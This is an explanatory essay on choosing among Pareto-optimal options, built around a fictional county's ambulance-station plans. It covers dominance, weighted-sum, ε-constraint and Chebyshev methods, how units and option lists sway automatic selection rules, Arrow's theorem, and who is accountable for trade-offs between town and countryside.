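# Choosing among Pareto-optimal options, and who should answer for the choice

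## Options, objectives and dominance

A multi-objective decision is a choice that has to serve several aims at once, where doing better on one usually means doing worse on another. Examples include buying a house, designing a bridge and siting a power station. The central idea for analysing such choices is dominance, a rule that eliminates an option if another is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. Economists had this idea by the late nineteenth century, and engineers and mathematicians later built a large field on it. Applying the rule usually leaves several options, and someone then has to choose among them on other grounds.

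### Five plans for one county

A fictional county has one large town and a lot of countryside. Its ambulance service can afford a fixed number of stations, and the planners have drawn up five plans for placing them. They score each plan on how many lives it would save in a year and what percentage of rural residents an ambulance would reach within 30 minutes.

| Plan | Lives saved per year | Rural residents reached within 30 minutes (%) |
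|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 90 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 60 |
| D | 40 | 90 |
| E | 60 | 55 |

Each plan is an *option*, something the county could do. Saving lives and reaching rural residents are the *objectives*, the things the decision is meant to achieve. Each objective is measured on its own scale. A plan's pair of scores is its *result*, so the result of A is (100, 20).

Now for the rule. Write X for the set of available options and *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ for the objectives, each scaled so that a higher number is better. Option *x* **dominates** option *y* if *x* is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

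*f*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *f*ᵢ(*y*) for every *i*, and *f*ⱼ(*x*) > *f*ⱼ(*y*) for at least one *j*.

An option is **non-dominated**, or **Pareto-optimal**, if no other option in X dominates it. The **Pareto frontier** is the set of results that the non-dominated options give:

{(*f*₁(*x*), …, *f*ₖ(*x*)) : *x* is a non-dominated option in X}.

The options are plans for where to park ambulances, and the frontier is a set of points on a graph of their scores. *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) gives the same definition with the inequalities reversed, because optimisation theorists prefer to minimise objectives. Putting a minus sign in front of each score converts one version into the other. According to *Introduction to Multiobjective Optimization* (Miettinen, 2008), "nondominated", "efficient", "noninferior" and "Pareto optimal" are usually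 synonyms, though some writers use "efficient" only for the options and "nondominated" only for their results.

In the county, C dominates E because it saves more lives (70 against 60) and reaches more rural residents (60% against 55%). That is enough to eliminate E, even though no other plan dominates it. A and B save more lives than E but reach fewer rural residents, and D reaches more rural residents but saves fewer lives.

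The other four plans all remain. In descending order of lives saved, they are (100, 20), (90, 50), (70, 60) and (40, 90). The second value rises as the number of lives saved falls, so none of these plans is at least as good as another on both objectives. These four points form the frontier.

The phrase "better on at least one" matters when there are ties. Suppose a plan has the result (100, 15). No plan beats it on both objectives, since none saves more than 100 lives. But A saves just as many and reaches more rural residents, so there is no reason to keep the plan, and the definition excludes it. A stricter test, which excludes an option only if a rival is better on *every* objective, would keep it. Theorists call the options that survive this stricter test weakly Pareto-optimal, and study them mainly because they are sometimes easier to compute.

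### What dominance does and doesn't settle

Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, quotes Rosenthal, who held that a rational decision-maker would never deliberately select a dominated point, and that this was probably the only important claim in multi-objective optimisation that nobody would dispute. The claim assumes that more of each objective is always better. Rosenthal gave a deer population as an exception, because people generally like to see more deer only up to the point where the deer eat all the forest undergrowth.

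It also needs the list of objectives to be complete. If the county's planners are still drawn to E after seeing that C beats it, they may be confused, or they may care about something that isn't in the table, such as cost or the state of the existing buildings. Miettinen similarly observes that a decision-maker who is content with a dominated solution may be working with an objective that no one has written down.

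Eliminating E implies that C is better than E, but not that A is. Someone who cares mostly about rural access could sensibly rank E, at 55%, above A, at 20%. A is on the frontier only because no available plan dominates it, and a non-dominated option can still be a very bad choice.

Whether an option is non-dominated also depends on which other options are available. If the road to C's best site turns out to be unusable and C is dropped, E becomes non-dominated, although nothing about E has changed. If a planner instead finds a sixth plan with the result (95, 65), it dominates B, C and E, and only A and D remain non-dominated alongside it. Looking for better options is therefore often more useful than deliberating over the current ones, as long as there are better options to find.

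Once the search is over, the county can save more lives only by reaching fewer rural residents, and the reverse. Going from A to B gives up 10 lives a year and brings another 30% of rural residents within reach. Going from B to C gives up 20 lives for another 10%, and going from C to D gives up 30 lives for another 30%. These are facts about the plans, but whether any of the exchanges is worth making is a different kind of question, and dominance can't settle it. This is because pairs of numbers have only a partial order. For example, (3, 3) is more than (1, 1), but (1, 3) is neither more nor less than (3, 1).

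### A real shortlist

Real ambulance planning produces the same pattern on a larger scale. *Multi-Criteria Ambulance Location Problem*, a 2023 preprint by Münch, Leithäuser and colleagues, describes work for two local councils in Rhineland-Palatinate, in southwest Germany, that had to replace 11 outdated stations. The one study area it presents in detail had more than 450,000 inhabitants. The task there was to choose four sites from 17 candidates, with 13 neighbouring stations kept where they were. Every plan had to meet the state's requirement that an ambulance can drive from a station to every public road within 15 minutes. The researchers set two objectives: the number of people reached within 5 minutes and the number reached within 10.

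They found the frontier with the ε-constraint method, a standard technique. The analyst sets a minimum for one objective, finds the plan that does best on the other while meeting that minimum, then raises the minimum and repeats. Seventeen sites allow 2,380 sets of four, and sixteen plans were Pareto-optimal.

That huge reduction still left the councils with their original problem. The plan with the best 5-minute coverage put stations in the urban areas, where many people live close together. The plan with the best 10-minute coverage spread them in a zigzag across mainly rural parts of the area. Moving slightly away from either extreme gained a lot on one objective and lost little on the other. But 16 plans remained, and Münch and colleagues say clearly that their model does not make the "moral decision" between rural and urban sites, which they leave to the decision-makers.

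### Two meanings of "Pareto"

Many choices among non-dominated options are not moral decisions. A traveller who takes the slow train because it is cheaper has picked a point on a frontier between time and money, and the choice need not matter to anyone else.

The answer involves two senses of the word "Pareto". So far it has referred to the several objectives of one decision-maker, but the economists who came up with the idea were thinking about several people. Francis Edgeworth set out the concept in 1881, and Vilfredo Pareto developed it further from 1896 as part of his work on the welfare of a society's members. In this older sense, a situation is Pareto-efficient if no available change would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Miller's encyclopedia entry *Pareto principle* (1998) illustrates this with a group sharing a basket of fruit. Each person starts with the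 same mix of apples, peaches and cherries. If some of them can swap so that they enjoy their fruit more and no one enjoys theirs less, then under the principle they should swap, and continue until no such improvement is left.

The two senses are formally identical, since the definition of dominance is the same whether *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the score on objective *i* or the welfare of person *i*, but they are very different ethically. The traveller loses an hour and keeps the money, so the same person has both the gain and the loss and is well placed to compare them. When one person gains and another loses, neither is well placed to make that comparison, and the loser may reasonably ask who decided.

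The first sense turns into the second whenever each objective mainly benefits a different group. Suppose most of the extra lives saved under plan A are in the town, because most emergencies happen there. Then "lives saved" largely measures how well the town does, and "rural residents reached" measures how well the countryside does. If the health service moves from A to B, it gives up some of one objective for more of the other, and as a result townspeople lose protection and rural people gain it.

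Researchers who study ambulance siting treat this as normal. Traditional models maximise the demand that ambulances can cover. *Improving emergency service in rural areas* (Chanta, Mayorga and McLay, 2014) points out that such models favour densely populated areas and lengthen the wait in rural ones. *Fairness or efficiency* (Grot, Nagel and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern within metropolitan regions, where city centres get better coverage than suburbs. The subtitle of *Spatial allocation of emergency medical services* (Felder and Brinkmann, 2002) presents the conflict as a choice between minimising the death rate and providing equal access.

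A common response is to add fairness as a second objective. The survey *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021) lists the three versions that Chanta and her co-authors tried: minimise the longest distance from an uncovered zone to its nearest open station, minimise the number of uncovered rural zones, or minimise the number of uncovered zones of any kind. Grot and colleagues instead maximise the coverage of the worst-covered area, or use the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. All of these make the conflict between groups visible, which is better than hiding it in a total, but they don't resolve it.

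Objectives match groups only roughly, which can mislead. Suppose that in the county's one seemingly easy comparison, C against E, E has a station in a remote valley and C moves it to a busier crossroads. Rural coverage rises from 55% to 60% and the county saves ten more lives a year, but people in the valley wait longer. C dominates E for a planner with those two objectives, yet moving from E to C is not an improvement in Pareto's sense, because it leaves somebody worse off. C is very likely still the right choice between the two. However, the planners would be wrong to tell people in the valley that nobody loses, because dominance here compares only two totals.

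### Finding, choosing, answering

Getting from five plans to a row of ambulance stations involves three tasks, and it helps to keep them apart.

One task is finding the frontier, which is technical work. It can be difficult when there are millions of options, and it depends on a model that may be wrong. Münch and colleagues, for example, wrongly assumed that an ambulance is always at its station when a call comes in, so they treated their 16 plans as a first stage and followed up with expert discussion and simulation. But mistakes in this task are ordinary errors that others can point out. If an analyst leaves E on the shortlist, anyone can show that C dominates it.

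Choosing a point on the frontier is a separate task. Two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to build A or B, and recalculating won't show that either is mistaken. Miettinen wrote in 1994 that every Pareto-optimal solution is equally good mathematically, and that selecting one takes information that the objective functions do not contain. A decision-maker might supply that information by setting weights for adding the scores together, or simply by picking an option from the shortlist.

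The third task is answering for the choice, which means giving reasons to the people it affects, facing their objections, and bearing the consequences if it was a bad choice. Different people can do the three tasks. A consultancy might compute the frontier, a council might pick the plan, and the council's leader might have to explain it at a public meeting in the valley. Someone may also make the choice without anyone answering for it.

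Textbooks on optimisation cover the first task in depth but leave the second to a "decision-maker", whom they barely describe. Miettinen and colleagues expect a person with insight into the problem who can express preferences. They sort methods by whether this person contributes before, during or after the computation, or not at all. Miettinen adds in the 2008 chapter that the decision-maker should be an expert in the subject and need not know any optimisation theory. The glossary of DESDEO, a software package for multi-objective optimisation, similarly defines the decision-maker as a domain expert who can provide preference information.

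These descriptions cover what the decision-maker knows and can do, but not who appointed the decision-maker or whose interests the preferences should reflect. Miettinen (1994) comes closest, remarking that the decision-maker is usually responsible for the final solution, but the definition does not specify to whom. This is more a division of labour than an oversight, since the same work treats the problems of decision-making as a separate field of research and assumes a single decision-maker or a unanimous group.

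That assumption is harmless for an engineer tuning a steel-casting process. In the county it leaves out the whole difficulty, which is that the town and the countryside disagree. Requiring expertise doesn't help much either. By the DESDEO definition, the obvious decision-maker is the medical director of the ambulance service, who knows far more about emergency care than any councillor. The councillors might not qualify, though they are the ones the valley's residents can vote out.

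## The shape of the Pareto frontier and what a weighted sum can reach

A simple way to choose one plan from a shortlist is to give each objective a weight, multiply each plan's scores by those weights, and pick the plan with the highest total. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a language-model interface for multi-objective problems, credits this weighted-sum method to Zadeh in 1963. As long as every weight is positive, the method never picks a dominated plan. However, a non-dominated plan can fail to win under any weights, as the county's plan C does.

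### What the weighted sum picks

The total for option *x* is *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ(*x*). Suppose every weight is positive and option *x*\* has the highest total. An option that dominated *x*\* would have no lower weighted scores and at least one higher one, so its total would be higher than the highest total, which is impossible. So *x*\* is non-dominated. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) cites Geoffrion (1968) for this result.

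The proof fails if a weight is zero. Plan A dominates the imaginary plan with the result (100, 15), but if lives get all the weight, both plans total 100 and the formula could return either.

Now put a weight *w* on lives saved and 1 − *w* on rural coverage. The totals for the four non-dominated plans are:

- A: 100*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 + 80*w*
- B: 90*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 + 40*w*
- C: 70*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 + 10*w*
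- D: 40*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 50*w*

D has the highest total when *w* is below 4/9, B when it is between 4/9 and 3/4, and A when it is above 3/4. C never has the highest total, because it beats B only when *w* is below 1/3 and beats D only when *w* is above 1/2.

(A *w* of 1/2 treats one life a year as worth one percentage point of rural coverage. Whether anyone should accept that rate is a question about what weights mean, and the algebra here doesn't depend on it.)

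### Dents in the frontier

A non-dominated option is **supported** if it comes first under some set of non-negative weights, and **unsupported** otherwise. A, B and D are supported and C is unsupported.

The reason is visible on a graph with lives on the horizontal axis and rural coverage on the vertical one. For any given weights, all results with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and a higher sum means a line further out. Maximising the sum means sliding the line outwards until any further movement would leave every available result behind. C, at (70, 60), is six points below the straight line from B to D, which passes through (70, 66). Because of this dent in the frontier, the sliding line always passes C before it passes at least one of B and D.

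A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. When the set of results is convex, the frontier has no dents and every non-dominated option is supported. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, state a slightly more general version, in which the set needs to be convex only after adding every result that is worse than an available one.

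The results that beat a non-dominated result *p* on every objective form a quadrant with its corner at *p*, and no available result lies inside it. The quadrant and the set of available results are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) separates them, and it must pass through *p*. The line's slope gives the weights. None of them can be negative, because then part of the quadrant would lie on the wrong side of the line.

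Some of the weights may have to be zero, though. Suppose the available results are all the points on or under the curve *y* = 1 − *x*⁴, with *x* and *y* both between 0 and 1. This set is convex, and the point (0, 1) is non-dominated. Moving along the curve from there to *x* = 0.1 gains 0.1 of *x* and loses 0.0001 of *y*, a ratio of a thousand to one. Moving only to *x* = 0.01 gives a ratio of a million to one. The ratio grows without limit as the move shrinks, so (0, 1) has the highest weighted sum only if the weight on *x* is zero.

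Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2026) give the general relation in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*. With two objectives and positive weights, moving away from the winning option never gains more of one objective per unit lost of the other than the ratio of the weights. The two authors consider very steep and very flat stretches of a frontier irrelevant in practice and propose cutting them off before the search starts. That seems reasonable for most engineering, but the analyst must set the limit on steepness, and the decision-maker never sees the options beyond it.

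Writers disagree about whether an option counts as supported if a weighted sum can reach it only with a zero weight. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, allows zero weights and warns that the literature has several conflicting definitions. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) requires strictly positive weights. According to *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026), the definitions coincide for combinatorial problems with two objectives, such as choosing a set of sites from a list. C is unsupported under every definition.

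Any short list of separate options is likely to have dents in its frontier. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* points out that in combinatorial problems, the number of unsupported results can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Dents also occur in problems with continuous choices, such as topology optimisation, where a computer calculates where to put material in a structure such as a bridge. De Weer and colleagues found that the frontiers in this field consist of pieces of several local ones, and can be dented or even broken into separate parts. Engineers have often reported smooth, convex frontiers there, and De Weer and colleagues note that most published frontiers come from either weighted sums or the ε-constraint method. A weighted sum can't show a dent, so a frontier traced that way looks convex whether or not it is.

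### Tossing a coin between B and D

Suppose the county draws lots to choose between B, with probability 0.6, and D, with probability 0.4. On average, the lottery saves 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70 lives a year and reaches 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 90 = 66% of rural residents. This average result dominates C, which also saves 70 lives a year but reaches only 60% of rural residents.

This also shows why C never wins. The lottery's weighted total is the average of B's and D's, so if the lottery's total is higher than C's, then B's or D's must be too.

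But nobody in the county would ever live with the result (70, 66). They would get B, with 50% of rural residents covered, or D, with 40 lives saved. Someone who thinks that coverage below 60% is unacceptable and that 40 lives is far too few could sensibly prefer C for certain. The average matters if the choice comes up many times. A health ministry with a hundred similar counties could build B in sixty of them and D in forty, and it would do better in total than with C everywhere. (The people in the forty counties might still ask why they got D.)

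Some people think that averages are what count much more generally. Nisan (2013), in *A fungibility theorem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses mixing to argue that anyone with several values should maximise a weighted sum of them. Nisan credits the theorem to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person cares about several things, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation. They can put a number on each, and when only one of them is at stake they want its expected amount to be as high as possible.
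2. The person chooses a policy for the rest of their life, meaning a rule for what to do after every possible series of observations.
3. Tossing a coin between two policies is also a policy, and its expected results lie on the straight line between theirs. So the set of expected results is convex.
4. By the converse theorem above, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights.

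So if a policy maximises no such weighted sum, it isn't Pareto-optimal, and another available policy would bring more of at least one value without reducing any of the others. The ratio of two weights is then the rate at which to trade one value for the other.

The mathematics is correct, so the comments under the post mostly dispute the assumptions. One commenter imagines someone who needs both food and water to survive, and who can have 1,000 units of food, 1,000 units of water, or 100 units of each. A coin toss between the first two options gives 500 units of each on average, but the person dies in about a day whichever way it lands, whereas 100 units of each would last a hundred days. Another commenter replied that the example lists the wrong values, since the person wants to survive and food and water are only means to that. On this view, the theorem holds if "days survived" replaces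 food and water in the list.

That reply saves the theorem, but to write the right list, the person must already know how food and water combine. Working out how objectives combine was the original problem. In the county, rural coverage may be like water: an extra point matters a lot at 20% and much less at 90%. If so, the average of 50% and 90% is the wrong measure.

A related objection involves fairness. Someone with one sweet and two children, Alice and Bob, may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either of them. But an average of the values of "Alice gets it" and "Bob gets it" can't be higher than both. If the coin toss counts as part of the outcome, a mixture of two policies no longer has the average of their results, and step 3 fails. Nisan answered by assuming a source of chance that the person is indifferent to, which rules out this kind of fairness.

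Several commenters also pointed out that the weights needed to single out a given Pareto-optimal choice depend on the frontier, so a different set of options may require different weights. And someone who finds the weights by picking a point they like and working backwards has already decided without them. Nisan replied that a person who chooses one policy for all future situations faces only one frontier, and so needs only one set of weights. But he accepted that the theorem doesn't help people find them.

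So the fungibility theorem is a good argument for weighted sums when only expected amounts matter and the objectives contribute independently. A county that will build only one set of stations has no obvious reason to accept either condition, and it shouldn't drop C just because a lottery beats it in expectation.

### Two methods that can reach C

If C belongs on the shortlist, the analyst needs a method that can find it. Bachtler names two methods that researchers typically use to find every non-dominated result.

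One is the ε-constraint method, which Münch and colleagues used for their sixteen plans. In the county, with lives as the objective to maximise and a rising floor under rural coverage, it goes as follows:

1. With no floor on rural coverage, A wins with 100 lives. It covers 20%.
2. Require more than 20%. A drops out, and B wins with 90 lives. It covers 50%.
3. Require more than 50%. That leaves C, D and E, and C wins with 70 lives. It covers 60%.
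4. Require more than 60%. Only D is left.
5. Require more than 90%. Nothing is left, and the search ends.

Maximizing one objective while setting a floor under each of the others can select any non-dominated option, including one in a dent in the frontier. If each floor is set at the level the option reaches, no rival can meet the floors and do better on the remaining objective, because that rival would dominate the option.

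Without a floor, the plan (100, 15) would tie with A, so the analyst should use the other objective to break ties. De Weer and colleagues point out that an analyst who doesn't know the frontier in advance can easily set a floor that no option meets, or one so low that it makes no difference.

The other is the weighted Chebyshev method (also spelled Tchebycheff). It starts from the ideal point, which combines the best available score on each objective. Here that is (100, 90), with the lives of A and the rural coverage of D. No plan achieves it. The analyst works out how far each plan falls short on each objective, multiplies the shortfalls by weights, and picks the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, one can simply compare the shortfalls:

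| Plan | Shortfall in lives | Shortfall in rural coverage | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| E | 40 | 35 | 40 |

C wins, but each of the other three options wins under some other weights. If *v* is the weight on the shortfall in lives and 1 − *v* is the weight on the shortfall in coverage, D wins when *v* is below 1/3, C between 1/3 and 4/7, B between 4/7 and 7/8, and A above 7/8.

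Unlike the weighted sum, this method doesn't let a large surplus on one objective make up for a bad shortfall on another. On the graph, results that tie under this method form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach into a dent in the frontier.

To find a particular non-dominated option, the analyst weights the shortfall on each objective by one divided by that option's own shortfall on it. The option's largest weighted shortfall is then 1. A rival could get below 1 only with a smaller shortfall on every objective, which is impossible because the option is non-dominated. If any of the option's shortfalls is zero, the analyst first moves the ideal point slightly further out to avoid dividing by zero. Ties need the same care as before. Here the Chebyshev formula is used only to search for options, though some analysts also use it to make the final choice.

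All three methods require judgement. Someone must choose the weights for the weighted sum, the floors for the ε-constraint method, and a different kind of weights for the Chebyshev method. In the ε-constraint method, a floor above 50% and up to 60% gives C, while a floor of 61% gives D.

### Even weights, uneven points

A weighted sum can give a misleading picture even of a frontier without dents. An analyst might try to map the frontier by setting *w* to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. In the county, those eleven runs return D five times and B and A three times each.

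Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explained why this happens on smooth curves too. The weights fix a slope, and the method returns the point where the frontier has that slope. Where the frontier is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes over a long distance, so a small change in the weights moves the solution across the whole stretch. Where it bends sharply, many weights give points that are close together. Evenly spaced points therefore usually require unevenly spaced weights, which the analyst can't work out without knowing the curve.

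On the curve *y* = 1 − *x*⁴, evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points. If *w* is the weight on *x* and 1 − *w* the weight on *y*, the weighted sum is largest where 4*x*³ = *w*/(1 − *w*), or at the end of the curve if that would put *x* above 1. Raising *w* from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the result from about (0.40, 0.98) to (0.47, 0.95). Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 moves the result from about (0.84, 0.51) to (1, 0), which skips half the range of *y*. Weights of 0.9 and 1 also give (1, 0). A decision-maker who saw only the eleven runs from *w* = 0 to *w* = 1 in steps of 0.1 might conclude that there were no options with *y* between 0.51 and 0, when there is a continuous range of them.

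In 1998, Das and Dennis proposed normal boundary intersection as a remedy. With two objectives, the analyst draws a straight line from the best result on one objective to the best result on the other, spaces points evenly along it, and searches outwards from each point at a right angle to the line until reaching the edge of what is possible. In their MIT lecture notes, de Weck and Willcox describe the resulting spread as remarkably even, but warn that when the frontier has a deep enough dent, the method can return dominated points, which the analyst then has to filter out.

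### More objectives, fewer eliminations

With more than the two objectives considered so far, dominance eliminates far fewer options, because to dominate a rival, an option must also be at least as good on every additional objective.

Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978), in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors*, worked out how fast the frontier grows in a simple random model where an option's scores on different objectives are independent. With two objectives, if *n* options are ranked from best to worst on the first, the option in place *i* is non-dominated only if it has the best score on the second among the top *i*, which has probability 1/*i*. The expected number of non-dominated options is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, or roughly the natural logarithm of *n*. For *k* objectives, the expected number grows in proportion to (ln *n*)^(*k*−1). *Pareto points in growing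 dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) refines this to (ln *n*)^(*k*−1)/(*k* − 1)! for a fixed *k* as *n* becomes very large.

The German councils' problem had 2,380 possible sets of four sites. For 2,380 random options, the exact expected numbers are:

| Objectives | Expected number of non-dominated options |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 36 |
| 5 | 235 |
| 10 | 1,591 |

With ten objectives, dominance would eliminate only a third of the options. (The formula for very large *n* gives 152 for five objectives instead of 235, so it is a poor guide at this size.)

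As the number of objectives grows, dominance eventually stops ruling out any options. The chance that one random option matches or beats another on all *k* objectives is 1/2ᵏ, and *n* options make *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. With 2,380 options and 30 objectives, the chance that any option dominates another is about half a percent at most. Ilienko and Jin show that, for large *n*, this change comes at around 2.885 × ln *n* objectives, or about 22 here. Well beyond that number, the frontier almost certainly contains every option.

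Real objectives are rarely independent. If two objectives rise and fall together, using both eliminates nearly as many options as using one alone. If they conflict, the frontier is larger than the random model predicts. With two objectives, the councils had sixteen Pareto-optimal plans where the model predicts about eight, and four of the county's five options are Pareto-optimal where it predicts 2.3. The table is best read as showing how quickly the numbers rise, not as a forecast for any particular case.

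Still, adding an objective to settle a dispute tends to lengthen the shortlist. Suppose the county's planners respond to complaints from the valley by adding a third objective, a short wait for the most remote households. E has a station in the valley and C doesn't, so E does better on the new objective. C no longer dominates E, and all five plans are back on the shortlist.

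## Automatic rules for picking one point

Analysts have proposed several formulas that take the scores and return a single option, and using one becomes more tempting as the shortlist grows. Nobody has to state how much rural coverage a life is worth, but each formula still sets that trade-off, often through the choice of units or the list of options. The formulas are therefore not neutral, and a county that adopts the result of one still has to defend favouring the town or the countryside.

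### Any survivor can come first

A **value function** gives each option one number so that better options get higher numbers. It is increasing if a better score on any objective, with the others unchanged, always raises the number. If the list of options is finite, every non-dominated option ranks first under some increasing value function, even an option like C that no weighted sum can rank first.

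For C, with *L* for lives saved and *R* for the percentage of rural residents reached, one such function is:

*v* = min(*L* − 70, *R* − 60) + 0.01 × [(*L* − 70) + (*R* − 60)]

C scores 0, A −40.1, B −9.9, D −30 and E −10.15. Every plan other than C is worse than C on at least one objective, which makes the first term negative. The small second term ensures that any improvement raises the score. The same formula selects any other non-dominated plan if that plan's scores replace 70 and 60 and 0.01 is small enough.

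A similar construction shows that all 24 orders of the four surviving plans are consistent with wanting more lives saved and more rural residents reached. For any chosen order, we number the plans from 4 for the best down to 1. Each possible result then scores the highest number among the plans it matches or beats on both objectives, or 0 if there are none, plus a tiny bonus for each life saved and each percentage point of rural residents reached. The score increases with each objective, and the plans keep the chosen order because none of them dominates another. A formula that ranks B above C must therefore rely on some further assumption.

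### Four formulas, two answers

Most formulas start by rescaling. For each objective, the analyst subtracts the worst score among the four plans and divides by the range. Lives run from 40 to 100 and rural coverage from 20% to 90%, so A becomes (1, 0), B (0.83, 0.43), C (0.50, 0.57) and D (0, 1). Four common rules then work as follows:

- **Equal weights:** add the rescaled scores and pick the highest total.
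- **Knee point:** draw a straight line between the two extreme results and pick the plan that lies farthest beyond it. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) uses a distance of this kind.
- **Smallest maximum shortfall:** apply the Chebyshev formula with equal weights, measuring shortfalls as shares of the range, and pick the plan whose larger shortfall is smallest.
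- **Nash product:** measure each plan's gains from a baseline, multiply them, and pick the highest product. The mathematician John Nash proposed it for bargaining, where the baseline is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Here the baseline is the worst value on each objective, 40 lives and 20%.

| Plan | Sum of rescaled scores | Distance beyond the line | Larger shortfall | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
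| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1.26 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1,500 |
| C | 1.07 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1,200 |
| D | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Three rules pick B and one picks C, but two of the three that pick B, equal weights and the knee point, are the same rule when there are two objectives and the results are rescaled this way. The extreme results are always at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a plan's distance beyond the line between them is its total minus 1, divided by √2.

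The rules that pick B let its many lives saved make up for its modest rural coverage, while the rule that picks C does not. Nothing in the county's scores shows which approach is right.

### Units

If the planners skip the rescaling and add lives per year to percentage points, B wins with 140, against 130 for C and D and 120 for A. If they count lives per decade instead, A wins with 1,020, against 950 for B. If they count rural residents rather than percentages, and the county has 50,000 of them, D wins easily with 45,040. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because the units determine whether a life saved each year counts as much as one percentage point of coverage, ten percentage points, or one rural resident reached.

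The Nash product avoids this problem. Counting lives per decade instead of per year multiplies every product by ten, which doesn't change the ranking. But the choice of baseline matters a lot. Suppose the county's present stations save 30 lives a year and reach 40% of rural residents, and the planners measure gains from that baseline. A drops out because it would reach fewer rural residents than the present stations. The products for the other plans are 600 for B, 800 for C and 500 for D, so C wins.

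Multiplying the gains also gives a 1% increase in the gain in lives the same weight as a 1% increase in the gain in coverage. An analyst could square the gain in coverage before multiplying, and the formula would still be independent of units. With the original baseline, C would then beat B by 48,000 to 45,000.

### Options nobody would choose

Rescaling by the range also removes the dependence on units, but it makes the result depend on which plans are on the list. With the four surviving plans, equal weights treat 60 lives as worth 70 percentage points, or 1.17 points per life. Nobody decided on that rate. It comes from A's poor rural coverage and D's poor record on saving lives, and it changes when the list does:

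| Plans that set the ranges | Range of lives | Range of coverage | Points per life | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 60 | 70 | 1.17 | B |
| B, C, D | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | B and D tie |
| B, C, D and a plan at (30, 45) | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | D |
| B, C, D and a plan at (39, 30) | 51 | 60 | 1.18 | B |
| A, B, C, D and a plan at (0, 91) | 100 | 71 | 0.71 | D |

B saves 50 more lives than D, and D reaches 40 points more of the rural population, so D ranks above B whenever a life counts for less than 0.8 points. B, C and D all dominate the plans at (30, 45) and (39, 30). Yet a consultant could get D chosen by adding the first plan to the list, or B chosen by adding the second.

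Deleting dominated plans before working out the ranges removes those two. It doesn't remove the plan at (0, 91), which saves nobody but is undominated because it reaches one percentage point more than D. It also doesn't explain why dropping A, which wasn't winning, should turn a clear win for B into a tie.

A better solution is to set the ends of each scale in advance, so that the list of options can't affect them. But this gives the decision to whoever sets the ends. If coverage runs from 0 to 100% and lives from 0 to 120, B wins, but if lives run from 0 to 130 instead, D wins.

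The other rules have the same weakness when the list sets their scales or baselines. Adding a dominated plan at (50, 5) makes the smallest maximum shortfall switch from C to B. Dropping A raises the worst coverage to 50%, so B's Nash product falls to zero and C wins. (Similar reversals have caused a long dispute about the analytic hierarchy process, a method based on pairwise comparisons.)

### Using only rankings

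Perhaps the mistake is to use amounts at all. The planners might decide to rely only on each objective's ranking of the plans, and look for a rule that combines the rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a famous theorem about combining the preferences of several people, and it has an exact counterpart for objectives. Adapted from the statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the conditions on the rule are:

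1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. It always produces an overall ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
3. If one option is ahead of another on every objective, it is ahead overall.
4. No objective is a dictator, meaning that an option ahead on that objective is always ahead overall.
5. The overall order of two options depends only on how each objective ranks those two.

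With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

For two objectives, suppose the rule puts B above C when B is ahead on lives and C on coverage. By condition 5, it must do so whenever B and C compare in that way, whatever D's scores are. If D reached 55% of rural residents instead of 90%, C would be ahead of D on both objectives, so the rule would put C above D, and therefore B above D. B, at 50%, would be ahead of D only on lives, so by condition 5 the rule must put B above D whenever B is ahead on lives and D on coverage. Repeating this step with other imagined scores extends the result to every pair of plans, which makes lives a dictator. If the rule puts C above B instead, the same argument makes coverage a dictator. If the rule ties B and C, C would still be above D in the imagined case, so B would be too. Lives would then decide every pair, including B and C, which contradicts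 the tie.

*Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (Arrow and Raynaud, 1986) examines how to rank many industrial options on criteria that may conflict or have no common measure. Whether Arrow's impossibility theorem matters for such problems is controversial. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) reviews a dispute among engineers in which Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that choosing between designs on several criteria has the same structure as choosing between policies for several people.

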